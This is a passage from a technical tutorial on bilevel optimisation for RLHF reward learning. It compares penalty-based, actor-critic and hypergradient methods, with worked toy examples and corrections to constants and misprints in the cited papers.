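The value penalty sums the same quantities b(s) along the policy's whole path, discounted by γ^t. Suppose a single state repeats forever, with γ = 0.9, rewards of 1 and 0 for two actions, and τ = 0. The best policy earns 10 and a 50/50 policy earns 5, so the value penalty is 5. The optimal action values are 10 and 9, which average 9.5 under the 50/50 policy, so the Bellman penalty is 0.5. The value penalty is ten times as large because it counts the mistake at every step.

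The value penalty is defined for any kind of policy, including a neural network, and its gradient in y is an ordinary policy gradient with the sign reversed. The Bellman penalty assumes a table with a separate probability for every state and action, and needs the optimal action values. But it is strongly convex in the policy whenever τ > 0, so it curves upwards in every direction from a single minimum.

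### One prompt and two responses

When a language model answers a prompt with one complete response, there are no later actions and the two penalties coincide. With the KL regulariser, the formula for the best policy π⋆ from the previous section turns them into

p = τ · KL(π_y ‖ π⋆).

Substituting r = τ log(π⋆/π_ref) + τ log Z into the objective gives a value of τ log Z for the best policy and τ log Z − τ · KL(π_y ‖ π⋆) for the current policy. The penalty is the difference between them, τ · KL(π_y ‖ π⋆).

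Take a reward gap of 3, τ = 1, a uniform reference and a policy that still gives each response half the time. The best policy gives the better response 95.3% of the time, so

p = 0.5 log(0.5/0.953) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.047) = 0.855.

Raising the probability of the better response lowers this penalty, initially at a rate of 3 per unit of probability. Widening the reward gap raises the penalty at a rate of 0.953 − 0.5 = 0.453, which is the best policy's probability of the better response minus the current policy's. Shen and colleagues prove that, in general, the gradient of the value penalty in x is the expected gradient of the total reward under the best policy minus the same expectation under the current policy. The best policy also shifts when x changes, but because it already maximises the return, the shift has no effect on its return to first order, so the method needs no second derivatives.

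Descent on the penalty therefore both moves the policy towards the better response and shrinks the reward gap towards the value for which the current policy would already be optimal. The penalty is zero both for a gap of 3 with a 95.3% policy and for a gap of 0 with a 50/50 policy, so only the upper-level loss f can favour one pair over the other.

### What a penalised solution solves

At a finite λ, the minimiser of F_λ generally breaks the original constraint. It does solve a nearby problem exactly:

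minimise f(x, y) subject to p(x, y) ≤ δ_λ,

where δ_λ is the shortfall that the minimiser happens to have. If another pair (x, y) had a shortfall no larger than δ_λ and a lower f, it would also have a lower F_λ, which is impossible at a minimum. What remains is to show that δ_λ is small.

Suppose (x, y) minimises F_λ, and let y⋆ be the best policy for the same x. Switching from y to y⋆ saves λp(x, y) and changes f. The switch can't lower F_λ, so

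λ · p(x, y) ≤ f(x, y⋆) − f(x, y).

For the value penalty, Shen and colleagues bound the right-hand side by C, twice the largest absolute value of f. This gives p ≤ C/λ, so choosing λ ≥ C/δ keeps the shortfall within a tolerance δ. Their lemma also shows that if imperfect optimisation leaves F_λ within η of its minimum, then f is within η of the best value in the relaxed problem, and the shortfall is at most δ + η/λ.

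For the Bellman penalty they use more information. They assume that f is L-Lipschitz in the policy, meaning that moving the policy by some distance changes f by at most L times that distance. Strong convexity limits the distance between y and y⋆ to √(p/τ). The inequality above becomes λp ≤ L√(p/τ), and solving it for p gives

p ≤ L²/(τλ²).

The condition on λ is then λ ≥ L/√(τδ), as Shen and colleagues state it in the conference version of the paper. The toy problem has the same quadratic behaviour, where raising λ from 10 to 100 cut the shortfall by a factor of about 100.

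"Approximate" in these lemmas refers to the inner constraint. In the two-response problem with a gap of 3 and τ = 1, a tolerance of 0.01 means the policy may give the better response as little as 92.0% of the time, compared with 95.3% at the optimum. In the Bellman version, the policy is also within √(δ/τ) of the best one for its own reward, and the lowest achievable f in the relaxed problem differs from the exact value by at most L√(δ/τ). With L = τ = 1 and δ = 0.01, both bounds are 0.1.

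None of the lemmas bounds the distance between the learned x and the x of the exact solution. This is a real gap for RLHF, where x is the reward model. Two very different rewards can give nearly the same upper-level loss, and a small relaxation of the constraint can change which one is optimal.

### Gradient dominance

The bound for the value penalty assumes a global or near-global minimum of F_λ, but gradient descent may find only a local one. At a local minimum, f and the penalty could in principle balance while the policy still has a poor return for its reward.

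Gradient dominance excludes this for policies stored as tables of probabilities. It says that a policy far from optimal always has a direction of clear improvement. For any τ ≥ 0 and any convex set of policies,

max over π′ of ⟨∇V(π), π′ − π⟩ ≥ (1 − γ) · min_s ρ(s) · [V(π⋆) − V(π)].

The left-hand side is the largest first-order gain from moving towards another policy π′. If this gain is zero, the policy is optimal. This property can hold even when the return is non-convex.

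*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gave the original result for the case without regularisation, and Shen and colleagues extended it. The factor min_s ρ(s), the probability of the rarest starting state, reflects an exploration problem. If a policy never reaches a state, its gradient carries no information about how to act there, so a small gradient indicates a good policy only if the policy visits the states that an optimal one would visit. Starting in every state with positive probability guarantees some coverage of those states.

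Both the preprint and the conference version of Shen and colleagues' paper print this constant inverted, as 1/((1 − γ) min_s ρ(s)). Their proof leads to the form given above, and a later lemma in the preprint, about two-player games, does not invert it. The repeating one-state example shows that the printed constant is wrong. There the 50/50 policy is 5 short of the best return, and the largest first-order gain is also 5. The correct constant gives 5 ≥ 0.1 × 5, which is true, while the printed one gives 5 ≥ 10 × 5, which is false.

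The slip affects the choice of λ. At a local minimum of F_λ, the first-order gain available to the policy is at most L·D/λ, where D is the largest distance between two policies. The paper concludes that λ ≥ L·D/δ is enough. With the constant corrected, the condition becomes

λ ≥ L·D / (δ · (1 − γ) · min_s ρ(s)).

With 100 equally likely starting states, γ = 0.99, L = 1 and δ = 0.01, the largest distance D is √200, or about 14.1. The printed condition then requires λ ≥ 1,414, while the corrected one requires λ to be at least about 14 million. A large enough λ still works, so the qualitative result holds. But these are worst-case figures and can't be used to choose λ for a real problem, which may need a far smaller value.

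### Choosing λ

For a global solution the numbers are more manageable. If |f| ≤ 1, then C = 2, and a tolerance of 0.01 gives λ ≥ 2/0.01 = 200 for the value penalty. For the Bellman penalty with L = τ = 1, the same tolerance gives λ ≥ 1/√0.01 = 10. In the one-step problem the two penalties are the same function, so when the assumptions of both lemmas hold, 10 is enough for either. The factor of 20 comes from the proofs. The first allows f to change by its whole range when the policy moves to the optimum, while the second uses strong convexity to show that the policy has only a short way to go, so f can't change much. (The comparison loss is never negative, which halves its range and brings the first figure down to 100 if f stays between 0 and 1.)

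In longer problems, the same tolerance is also stricter for one penalty than for the other. In the repeating one-state example, a Bellman penalty of 0.01 corresponds to a value penalty of 0.1. Reducing the value penalty to 0.01 requires a Bellman tolerance of 0.001, and hence λ ≥ 32.

The Bellman figure needs one more correction because Shen and colleagues treat this penalty as τ-strongly convex, which is right for a single state. With several states, the average over ρ multiplies the curvature in each state by that state's probability, so the constant in Euclidean distance is τ · min_s ρ(s). With 100 equally likely states, the condition rises from λ ≥ 10 to λ ≥ 100. The probability of the rarest state therefore matters for both penalties, and a language model has very many possible prompts.

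As τ shrinks, the Bellman guarantee requires a larger λ and becomes less informative. The required λ grows as 1/√τ, reaching 100 at τ = 0.01 and 1,000 at τ = 0.0001, the weight Wolf and colleagues used in their experiments. The value-penalty condition requires a λ of 200 regardless of τ, which is the smaller requirement below τ = 0.0025. In the one-step problem, p is τ times a KL divergence, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows a divergence of 0.01 at τ = 1 but of 1 at τ = 0.01. At the same tolerance, the limit on the policy's distance from the optimum, √(δ/τ), reaches √2 at τ = 0.005, which is the maximum distance between any two policies for one prompt. Keeping the limit at 0.1 requires reducing δ in proportion to τ, and λ must then grow as 1/τ, to 100,000 at τ = 0.0001. At τ = 0 the lemma no longer applies.

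### A price that is too low or too high

The two-response problem from the previous section, with the same settings (a true gap of 3 and τ = 1), shows the effect of a weak penalty. This table gives the minimum of F_λ for several values of λ. As before, the calculation is not from the papers.

| λ | Learned gap | Policy gives better response | Best policy for that gap | Upper-level loss f | Penalty p |
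|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 0.442 | 0.855 |
| 0.1 | 2.10 | 59.1% | 89.1% | 0.462 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 72.5% | 79.0% | 0.536 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 75.8% | 76.4% | 0.558 | 0.0001 |
| Exact solution | 1.16 | 76.1% | 76.1% | 0.560 | 0 |

When λ = 0, suboptimality is not penalised. The reward model then recovers the true reward gap exactly, but the policy does not follow it. The policy stays at 50/50 because that produces the most pairs with two different responses. Raising λ brings the policy closer to optimal for the learned reward, but also moves the learned reward gap away from the true one. A higher λ therefore reproduces the nested problem's distortion more closely.

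A large penalty weight λ makes the problem hard to optimise. In the toy problem at λ = 100, F_λ is a narrow valley, with a curvature of 1,002 across it and 2 along it. Gradient descent diverges with step sizes larger than about 0.002. With a step size of 0.001, it needs about 350 steps to halve its distance to the solution along the valley floor, whereas direct descent on F in the first section halved the distance at every step. The step size allowed by Shen and colleagues' convergence theorem also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/λ.

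A large λ also magnifies mistakes. In the earlier example of a 50/50 policy and a reward gap of 3, the labels don't push the gap either way, because 3 is already correct. At λ = 200, however, the penalty pulls the gap down with a slope of 200 × 0.453, or about 91, so descent moves the reward away from its correct value until the policy catches up. If the inner solver also estimates the best policy's probability as 94.3% instead of 95.3%, the slope of the penalty is wrong by 0.01. Multiplying by λ makes this an error of 2, more than four times the largest slope that f can have in the gap. A larger λ therefore requires a more accurate inner solver. Kwon and colleagues reduce the harm from a large λ by starting with a small one and raising it during the run, which improves their bound on the total work.

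Another option is a penalty that works without increasing λ. *Exact-Penalty Prox-Linear Methods for Bilevel Optimization with ℓ₁ Lower-Level Gradient Penalty* (2026) penalises the sum of the absolute values of the inner gradient's components. Under the PL condition, this sum bounds the distance to an inner solution rather than the squared distance. In the toy problem the penalty is 2|y − 2x|, and the minimum is exactly x = 1, y = 2 for any λ of at least 2, whereas the squared penalty reaches that point only in the limit as λ grows. However, the absolute value is not differentiable at zero, so plain gradient descent no longer suffices. The argument also relies on the uniform PL condition, which the return in reinforcement learning is not known to satisfy.

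## Running the penalty algorithm

Shen and colleagues call their algorithm PBRL, for penalty-based bilevel reinforcement learning. It minimises f + λp by gradient descent on the reward parameters x and the policy parameters y together. The penalty p compares the current policy with the best policy for the current reward. That best policy is unknown, so every round begins by searching for it.

### One round of PBRL

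A round has four steps:

1. Hold the reward r_x fixed and train a separate policy, ŷ, until it is close to the best one for that reward. The routine that does this is the inner solver.
2. Estimate the gradient of the penalty, using ŷ in place of the best policy.
3. Multiply this gradient by λ and add the gradient of f.
4. Move x and y one step against the total, with the same step size for both, and project the result back into the allowed range. If a policy is a table of probabilities and the step would make two of them 1.02 and −0.02, the projection returns 1 and 0.

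For the inner solver, the analysis uses policy mirror descent, which shifts probability towards actions with higher values but limits how far each update can move. In the two-response problem with a uniform reference, an update changes the policy's log-odds ℓ (the logarithm of the ratio of its two probabilities) to

(ℓ + α_in · d) / (1 + α_in · τ),

where d is the reward gap and α_in is the solver's step size. With d = 3 and τ = α_in = 1, the log-odds go from 0 to 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, halving the distance to 3 each time. The probability of the better response rises from 50% to 81.8%, 90.5% and 93.2%, on its way to 95.3%.

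The convergence theorem requires that 20λ² times the squared error in the penalty gradient, averaged over the run, stay below a chosen accuracy, with some extra allowance while x and y are still moving quickly. Ignoring that allowance, an accuracy of 0.01 permits a gradient error of 0.0022 at λ = 10, which takes six of the updates above, and 0.00011 at λ = 200, which takes eleven. The number of inner updates therefore grows slowly with λ as long as the solver converges this fast. With the same α_in but τ = 0.0001, halving the distance would take about 6,900 updates.

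A language model has no table of probabilities to update in this way. Shen and colleagues also allow the solver to take T ordinary policy-gradient steps, as they did in their experiments on a leader-follower game. They used T = 1 and λ = 2 with the value penalty, and T = 10 and λ = 7 with the Bellman penalty. A single step can bring ŷ near the best policy only if ŷ carries over from one round to the next.

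### The gradient in the reward parameters

For RLHF with the value penalty, the gradient in x is

∇_x p = E_best[Σ γ^t ∇_x r_x(s_t, a_t)] − E_current[Σ γ^t ∇_x r_x(s_t, a_t)].

Samples from ŷ estimate the average under the best policy, and samples from y estimate the average under the current one. For a language model that gives one complete response per prompt, the algorithm generates responses from both policies, computes the gradient of each response's score with respect to x, and takes the difference between the two averages.

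The Bellman penalty needs different samples in longer problems. For the average it subtracts, the current policy takes only the first action and ŷ takes the rest. The penalty's gradient in y also contains the optimal action values, which the solver has to estimate.

Descent on the penalty lowers the scores of responses that ŷ gives more often than y, and raises the scores of those that y gives more often. Lowering a score helps when the response exploits an error in the reward model, but the same step also lowers the score of a better response that the current policy has not yet learned to give. Only the human labels in f can distinguish the two cases, because the penalty step uses none.

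The estimate is also noisy, because it is a small difference between two averages. At the λ = 10 solution of the two-response problem, the two policies' probabilities of giving the better response differ by about 0.007. The difference between one sample from each has a standard deviation of 0.60, so reducing the standard error to the size of the true difference takes about 7,600 samples from each policy. At λ = 100 the difference is ten times smaller, and the same relative precision takes a hundred times as many samples. Using the same prompts for both policies removes the noise that comes from the choice of prompts.

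### Why the algorithm keeps two policies

If one policy supplied both sets of samples, the two averages would be equal, the penalty would have no gradient in x, and the update would reduce to ordinary reward fitting. The penalty gradient depends on the difference between a policy that only maximises the reward and one that f also influences. In the toy problem, that difference is 2x − y. Multiplying it by 4λ gives the penalty gradient, which approximates the indirect term.

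For language models, the second policy adds a lot of computation and memory, because both models have to generate text in every round and both are trained. Weights, gradients and optimiser state commonly take 16 bytes per parameter in mixed-precision training with the Adam optimiser, so each model with 7 billion parameters would need 112 GB before it processes any text. Training two small sets of added weights on top of one shared, frozen model would reduce the memory needed, but would limit how closely ŷ could approach the best policy.

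At the end of a run, either y or ŷ could be deployed. The variable in the penalised problem is y, but ŷ should score higher under the learned reward. The choice matters most when λ is small. At λ = 1 in the two-response problem, an exact ŷ gives the better response 6.5 percentage points more often than y does.

### The gradient in the policy parameters

The value penalty's policy gradient needs only samples from y. The upper-level loss is harder, because y determines which pairs people see. Write ℓ_x(a,b) for the loss on one labelled pair of responses to prompt s. Then

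∇_y f = E[ℓ_x(a,b) · (∇_y log π_y(a|s) + ∇_y log π_y(b|s))].

This is also a policy gradient, with the reward model's prediction loss as the quantity to minimise. Subtracting the average loss from ℓ_x leaves the expected gradient unchanged and usually reduces the noise. Suppose the average loss is 0.65 and the reward gap between the two responses is 3. If the labeller picks the higher-reward response, the loss is 0.05, which is below average, so the update makes both responses more likely. If the labeller picks the other one, the loss is 3.05 and the update makes both less likely, even though one of them may be excellent.

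The formula holds only for pairs from the current policy, so an exact implementation needs new human labels at every step. Reusing an older pair requires a correction factor, the pair's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. For long responses this ratio is a product over hundreds of tokens and can be extremely large or small.

In their Atari experiments, Shen and colleagues kept a buffer of the latest 3,000 labelled pairs and added 16 new ones for each pass of reward training, so a pair stayed in the buffer for about 188 passes. The appendix gives the interval between passes as 300 policy updates in one place and 500 in another. At 300, a pair stayed for about 56,000 updates, so most of the pairs in the buffer came from earlier policies.

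In pseudocode, with V_x(y) for the regularised return, PBRL with the value penalty is:

```
choose λ, τ, step size α, inner steps T, rounds K
initialise x, y, ŷ
for k = 1 to K:
    repeat T times:
        improve ŷ under reward r_x
    A   = average of Σ γ^t ∇_x r_x over samples from ŷ
    B   = average of Σ γ^t ∇_x r_x over samples from y
    g_x = ∇_x f(x, y) + λ (A − B)
    g_y = ∇_y f(x, y) − λ ∇_y V_x(y)
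    (x, y) = project[(x, y) − α (g_x, g_y)]
```

The published listing writes the penalty constant as γ, which is a misprint for λ.

### One step per variable

Solving the inner problem fully in every round uses many samples on rewards that the next update will replace. The number of inner steps also depends on a target accuracy fixed in advance, so running the algorithm for longer does not improve the result beyond that target. Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, remove the inner loop and update every variable by one step in each round.

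Their algorithm is an actor-critic method that trains two policies (the actors) and two value-function estimates (the critics). One policy, ŷ, tracks the best policy for the current reward, as in PBRL. The other, y, tracks the policy that minimises f + λp for the current x. Because both policies move faster than x, the reward update approximates the hypergradient, and its error from using a finite λ is proportional to 1/λ.

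In the same notation as before, with V̂ and V for the two critics:

```
initialise x, y, ŷ, V, V̂ and starting states s, ŝ
for k = 0, 1, 2, ...:
    set α_x, α_y, α_V, λ, τ from their schedules
    sample action â from ŷ in state ŝ, giving next state ŝ′
    sample action a from y in state s, giving next state s′
    draw a sample ξ for estimating the gradients of f
    δ̂ = r_x(ŝ,â) − τ log π_ŷ(â|ŝ) + γ V̂(ŝ′) − V̂(ŝ)
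    δ = r_x(s,a) − τ log π_y(a|s) + γ V(s′) − V(s)
    update all five together, using the old values:
        x    ← x − α_x [∇_x f(x,y;ξ) + λ(∇_x r_x(ŝ,â) − ∇_x r_x(s,a))]
        ŷ    ← ŷ + α_y δ̂ ∇ log π_ŷ(â|ŝ)
        y    ← y + α_y [δ ∇ log π_y(a|s) − (1/λ) ∇_y f(x,y;ξ)]
        V̂(ŝ) ← V̂(ŝ) + α_V δ̂
        V(s) ← V(s) + α_V δ
    limit V and V̂ to the range of possible values
    for each trajectory: continue with probability γ, otherwise restart
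```

δ and δ̂ measure how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. This version follows the update for y in the paper's main text and appendix, because the algorithm box uses ŷ's parameters in part of that update. Zeng and colleagues write w for 1/λ and assume that ξ comes from a fixed distribution. But in RLHF, ξ is a labelled pair generated by y, so ∇_y f takes the log-probability form given above.

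On average, the random restarts scale the sampled gradient of the return to 1 − γ times the true gradient, but they do not scale the gradient of f. The effective penalty constant is therefore (1 − γ)λ. For example, when γ = 0.99, setting λ to 100 gives an effective constant of 1.

Zeng and colleagues' version trains five models: two policies, two critics and the reward model. If all five had 7 billion parameters, they would need 560 GB under the assumption above. An ordinary PPO stage trains one policy and one critic, which would need 224 GB.

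### Separate time scales

The algorithm works only if it updates its variables at different speeds. It should update the critics fastest, so that each policy has a usable value estimate, and the reward slowest, so that both policies can adapt to its changes.

The toy problem shows how the policy and reward step sizes affect convergence. We set λ = 100 and start at x = 5 and y = ŷ = 10, where alternation stopped. No critic is needed because the gradients are exact. With a policy step size of 0.2 and a reward step size of 0.02, x swings around the solution at 1.008, and the swings shrink by about 9% per round. Raising the reward step size to 0.2 makes them grow by about 7% per round, because x has already moved too far by the time the difference between ŷ and y reflects one change in x. Setting both step sizes to 0.05 restores convergence, but the swings shrink by only about 1% per round, so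 the algorithm converges much faster when only the reward is slowed.

In the proofs, every setting is a power of the round number. The table shows how much each one changes over a million rounds, for both a decaying and a fixed τ.

| Setting | With decaying τ | With fixed τ |
|---|---|---|
| Reward step size α_x | k^(−9/10): 250,000 times smaller | k^(−2/3): 10,000 times smaller |
| Policy and critic step sizes α_y, α_V | k^(−1/2): 1,000 times smaller | k^(−1/2): 1,000 times smaller |
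| Penalty constant λ | k^(3/20): 8 times larger | k^(1/6): 10 times larger |
| Regularisation weight τ | k^(−1/20): half its initial value | unchanged |

The policy and critic step sizes shrink at the same rate, so their ratio stays constant. But the ratio of the reward step size to the policy step size keeps falling, and with decaying τ it is 250 times smaller after a million rounds.

### Letting the entropy weight decay

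Zeng and colleagues regularise with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The bonus gives each reward a single best policy and strengthens the gradient towards it. It also changes the problem, since the best policy with the bonus is generally not the best without it. They therefore reduce the bonus's weight, τ, towards zero during the run to try to reach a stationary point of the original problem.

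Without regularisation, several policies may be equally good. Suppose three responses have rewards of 3, 3 and 0. Any mixture of the two best responses is then optimal. At τ = 1, the regularised policy gives each of these two a probability of 48.8% and the worst response 2.4%. At τ = 0.5, the worst response falls to 0.1%, and as τ approaches zero, the policy approaches an even split between the two best. Zeng and colleagues prove that, in general, the regularised policies converge to the optimal policy whose average entropy over the states it visits is highest. The "original problem" in their theorem uses this policy to break ties.

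As τ shrinks, the slope that pulls the policy towards its optimum weakens in proportion, so the reward has to be updated more slowly than with a fixed τ. The theoretical schedule takes 10²⁰ rounds to cut τ to a tenth of its initial value, so τ would stay nearly constant in any real run. Anyone who wants τ close to zero has to start it there or reduce it faster than the proof allows. Zeng and colleagues set it to zero in their language-model experiment.

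For language models, τ also probably shouldn't go to zero, because the KL penalty protects against drift to text that the reward model can't score reliably. In the two-response problem, setting τ to zero left the comparisons with no information about the reward. A decaying τ suits tasks where regularisation is only a computational aid, such as finding a path through a grid, but the version with fixed τ is better when the KL penalty is part of the goal.

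### Settings and warning signs

Most of the checks in this table follow from the definitions above. Neither paper tests them as diagnostics.

| Choice | Sign that it is too low | Sign that it is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Inner-solver accuracy | With x frozen, more training still raises ŷ's return; the estimated value penalty is negative | Most inner steps leave ŷ almost unchanged |
| Penalty constant λ | f is low, but ŷ scores far above y under the learned reward | Noise dominates the gradient in x, and f stops falling |
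| Regularisation weight τ | The policy repeats one response, so pairs are nearly identical | Large changes in the reward barely move ŷ |
| Reward step size relative to policy step size | Both policies have settled while x still drifts slowly in one direction | x oscillates, and ŷ is still improving each time the reward changes |
| Batch size | Two batches at the same x and y give gradients that point in different directions | A smaller batch gives nearly the same gradient |

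Checking for a negative penalty estimate is especially useful because the true value penalty is never negative. If y scores higher than ŷ by more than sampling error, the inner solver has failed and the gradient in x may have the wrong sign.

For Atari, Shen and colleagues used batches of 16 for the policy and 64 for the reward model. With these batch sizes, one pass through a full buffer is about 47 reward updates, so the policy made roughly 6 to 11 updates for each reward update, depending on which of the two intervals is right. They do not report λ for these games, but they do report a weight on the upper-level loss, which started at 0.001 and decayed during training. If the penalty had a weight of 1, λ started at 1,000 and increased. They found training "very sensitive" to the upper-level weight and chose it so that the upper-level loss converged stably.

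Changing one setting often means changing another. The PBRL theorem caps the step size at 1/(L_f + λL_p), where L_f and L_p bound how quickly the gradients of f and p can change. When τ is small, the bound on L_p grows as 1/τ for the value penalty, so halving τ or doubling λ can each halve the permitted step. For the Bellman penalty, it grows as 1/τ². The single-loop proof limits the reward step size α_x to a constant times α_y/λ, because λ multiplies every sampled difference between the two policies. If λ rises tenfold while α_x stays the same, each noisy sample can move the reward up to ten times as far before the policies adjust.

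## Other ways to handle the inner problem

A penalty method needs a second policy and a weight λ that is hard to set. Other methods avoid one or both of these but have different drawbacks. Most are still designed to find the exact solution of the nested problem, but the constrained method at the end of this section also changes that target.

### Differentiating through the optimum

Chakraborty and colleagues compute the hypergradient directly. The return V is flat at its maximum, so its gradient in the policy parameters is zero there, whatever the reward:

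∇_y V(x, y⋆(x)) = 0 for every x.

Since the left-hand side is always zero, its derivative in x is zero too. The reward parameters affect it both directly and through y⋆, which gives

V_yx + V_yy · dy⋆/dx = 0, so dy⋆/dx = −V_yy⁻¹ V_yx.

Here V_yy is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in the policy parameters, and V_yx holds the mixed second derivatives. In the toy problem, the inner loss (y − 2x)² has second derivatives 2 and −4, so dy⋆/dx = 4/2 = 2, as it should be. The chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

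dF/dx = ∂f/∂x − V_xy V_yy⁻¹ ∂f/∂y.

The A-PARL algorithm holds the reward fixed for K policy-gradient steps, evaluates this expression at the resulting policy, and takes one step in x. It needs only one policy and no penalty constant. The analysis assumes that all the derivatives are known exactly.

The inverse Hessian is the obstacle for large models. With 7 billion parameters, the matrix has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and would fill about 100 exabytes at two bytes each. A program can avoid storing it, because the formula needs only the product V_yy⁻¹ ∂f/∂y. Iterative solvers find that product by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector, and each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few gradients. But they need more iterations when the curvature is much smaller in some directions than in others.

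Small curvature also magnifies errors, so the calculation is most sensitive to them when the policy is most confident. Take the two-response problem with τ = 1 and the policy's log-odds as its only parameter. At a reward gap of 3, V_yy is −0.045 and V_yx is 0.045, so the log-odds rise by exactly 1 per unit of gap. If sampling noise shifts the estimate of V_yy by 0.01 in either direction, the calculated rise becomes 0.82 or 1.28. At a gap of 10, the policy is more confident and V_yy is only −0.000045.

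The return has exactly zero curvature in some directions. A softmax policy turns one number per action into probabilities, and adding the same constant to every number leaves the probabilities unchanged. The return is flat in that direction, so its Hessian has no inverse. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that every eigenvalue of the Hessian stays a fixed distance from zero, and they suggest tabular or softmax policies as suitable. A softmax policy meets this condition only after the redundant direction is removed, for instance by fixing one of the numbers at zero. Language models end in a softmax, and their many layers probably contain other redundancies that are harder to find.

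Estimating second derivatives from samples is also difficult. Zeng and colleagues object that it requires either a model of the environment's transitions or a prohibitive number of trajectories. The need for a transition model is not an obstacle for language models, because the next state is just the text so far plus the new token. Ding and colleagues warn that approximations to the hypergradient can be arbitrarily bad.

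A-PARL's printed formula for the Hessian also omits a term that an implementation needs to include. The printed formula averages reward times the second derivative of the log-probability. The full formula adds the outer product of the first derivative with itself to that second derivative before multiplying by reward and averaging. In the two-response problem without regularisation, a 50/50 policy with rewards of 3 and 0 has a true second derivative of zero, but the printed formula gives −0.375 because it omits a term equal to +0.375.

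### Using the formula for the best policy

An entropy bonus makes the second derivatives unnecessary. With a bonus of weight τ, the best policy satisfies

log π⋆(a|s) = [Q⋆(s,a) − V⋆(s)] / τ,

where Q⋆ and V⋆ are the optimal regularised values. This is called the Boltzmann policy. Differentiating both sides gives

∇_x log π⋆(a|s) = [∇_x Q⋆(s,a) − ∇_x V⋆(s)] / τ.

The policy's parameters have dropped out, and the Hessian with them. The derivatives of the values are also easy to interpret. As with the value penalty, the shift in the best policy has no first-order effect on its return, so ∇_x V⋆(s) is just the expected discounted sum of reward gradients ∇_x r_x along the best policy's path from s, and ∇_x Q⋆(s,a) is the same sum with the first action fixed at a. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2024), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*,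 prove this for finite sets of states and actions. The term that ordinary reward fitting drops then becomes

(1/τ) · E[ℓ_x · Σ(∇_x Q⋆ − ∇_x V⋆)],

where the sum covers every action in both members of the pair.

The two-response problem, with reward d for the better response and 0 for the worse, serves as a check. At d = 3 and τ = 1, ∇V⋆ is 0.953, and ∇Q⋆ is 1 for the better response and 0 for the worse.

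| Pair | Probability | Loss | Sum of ∇Q⋆ − ∇V⋆ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both better | 90.7% | 0.693 | +0.095 | +0.060 |
| One of each | 9.0% | 0.191 | −0.905 | −0.016 |
| Both worse | 0.2% | 0.693 | −1.905 | −0.003 |

The products add up to +0.041, which matches the indirect term calculated earlier from the loss itself.

When a language model gives one complete response per prompt, the indirect term is a covariance over the pairs the policy generates for the same prompt:

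(1/τ) · Cov(ℓ_x(a,b), ∇_x r_x(a) + ∇_x r_x(b)).

Gradient descent lowers the scores of responses that tend to appear in pairs with above-average loss. A program can estimate this gradient term without second derivatives by multiplying each pair's total score by the pair's loss minus the average loss, then differentiating once with the losses held fixed. The usual KL penalty gives the same expression as an entropy bonus because the reference policy doesn't depend on x.

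The formula still requires solving the inner problem, because it holds only at the best policy. In the earlier example with a gap of 3, mirror descent starts from a uniform policy and moves towards the optimum. After one update, the policy gives the better response 81.8% of the time, and the formula yields 0.095, more than double the correct 0.041. After three updates it yields 0.055. The factor 1/τ also magnifies sampling noise, by 10,000 when the regularisation weight τ is 0.0001. A small τ therefore causes problems similar to those caused by a large λ in a penalty method.

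### Finite problems and outside followers

Yang and colleagues differentiate the fixed-point equation satisfied by the value function of an entropy-regularised problem. The result contains the matrix inverse (I − γP)⁻¹, where P holds the best policy's transition probabilities between states. This inverse always exists when γ is below 1, so they don't have to assume an invertible Hessian. For a single repeating state with γ = 0.9, the inverse is 10.

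But the matrix has one row per state, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts. For larger problems, Yang and colleagues estimate the same derivatives from sampled trajectories.

*Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for a leader who can observe the follower's behaviour but can't control how the follower learns. One of its examples is a tax authority facing many different households. The upper-level variable can change the transitions and starting states as well as the reward. The algorithm samples a state and an action, then follows the follower's policy for a random number of steps, stopping with probability 1 − γ after each one. The chance of reaching step t is γ^t, so the undiscounted sum over the random path equals the discounted sum in expectation. With γ = 0.99,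 a path lasts about 100 steps on average.

The follower may use any training method that produces a policy close enough to the best one. If the policy is within δ of the best one on average, the bias this causes in the hypergradient is proportional to δ.

When the leader does control the follower's training, Thoma and colleagues shorten the inner solve by random early stopping. They write the hypergradient after a long run as a short-run estimate plus a series of corrections, each from a run about twice as long as the one before. In each round they compute only one correction, usually one from a short run, and divide it by the probability of having chosen it, so that the average is the same as if every run had been long. With ten levels of correction, the expected number of inner steps falls from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100, ignoring constants, but the estimates are noisier.

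### When the policy is a neural network

A neural network may be unable to represent the Boltzmann policy. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, extend the closed-form hypergradient to that case. They replace the derivatives of the values with two functions that treat the reward gradient as though it were itself a reward:

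W(s,a) = ∇_x r_x(s,a) + γ · E[U(s′)],

U(s) = the average of W(s,a) over the Boltzmann policy's actions.

The expectation is over the next state s′. The gradients ∇_x Q⋆ and ∇_x V⋆ have the same recursive form as ordinary value functions, so a method similar to Q-learning can estimate them. The Boltzmann policy is unavailable when the network can't represent it, so the algorithm averages over the current policy's actions instead. The update for x then uses (W − U)/τ in place of the exact (∇_x Q⋆ − ∇_x V⋆)/τ.

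The error depends on how far the network's best log-probabilities are from the Boltzmann policy's, and on how differently the two sets change with x. The second difference is harder to keep small, because a network that shares parameters between prompts may change its log-probabilities for the wrong prompts when the reward changes.

Suppose a policy has only one parameter and must use the same log-odds on two equally common prompts, whose reward gaps are 3 and 1. With a uniform reference and τ = 1, the best shared log-odds are 2, so the policy gives the better response 88.1% of the time on both prompts. Separate policies would give it 95.3% and 73.1% of the time. If the gap on one prompt rises by 0.1, the shared log-odds rise by 0.05 on both. The closed-form derivative predicts a rise of 0.1 on that prompt and no change on the other. The Hessian formula gives the correct rise of 0.05 on both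 because it differentiates through the network's own parameters.

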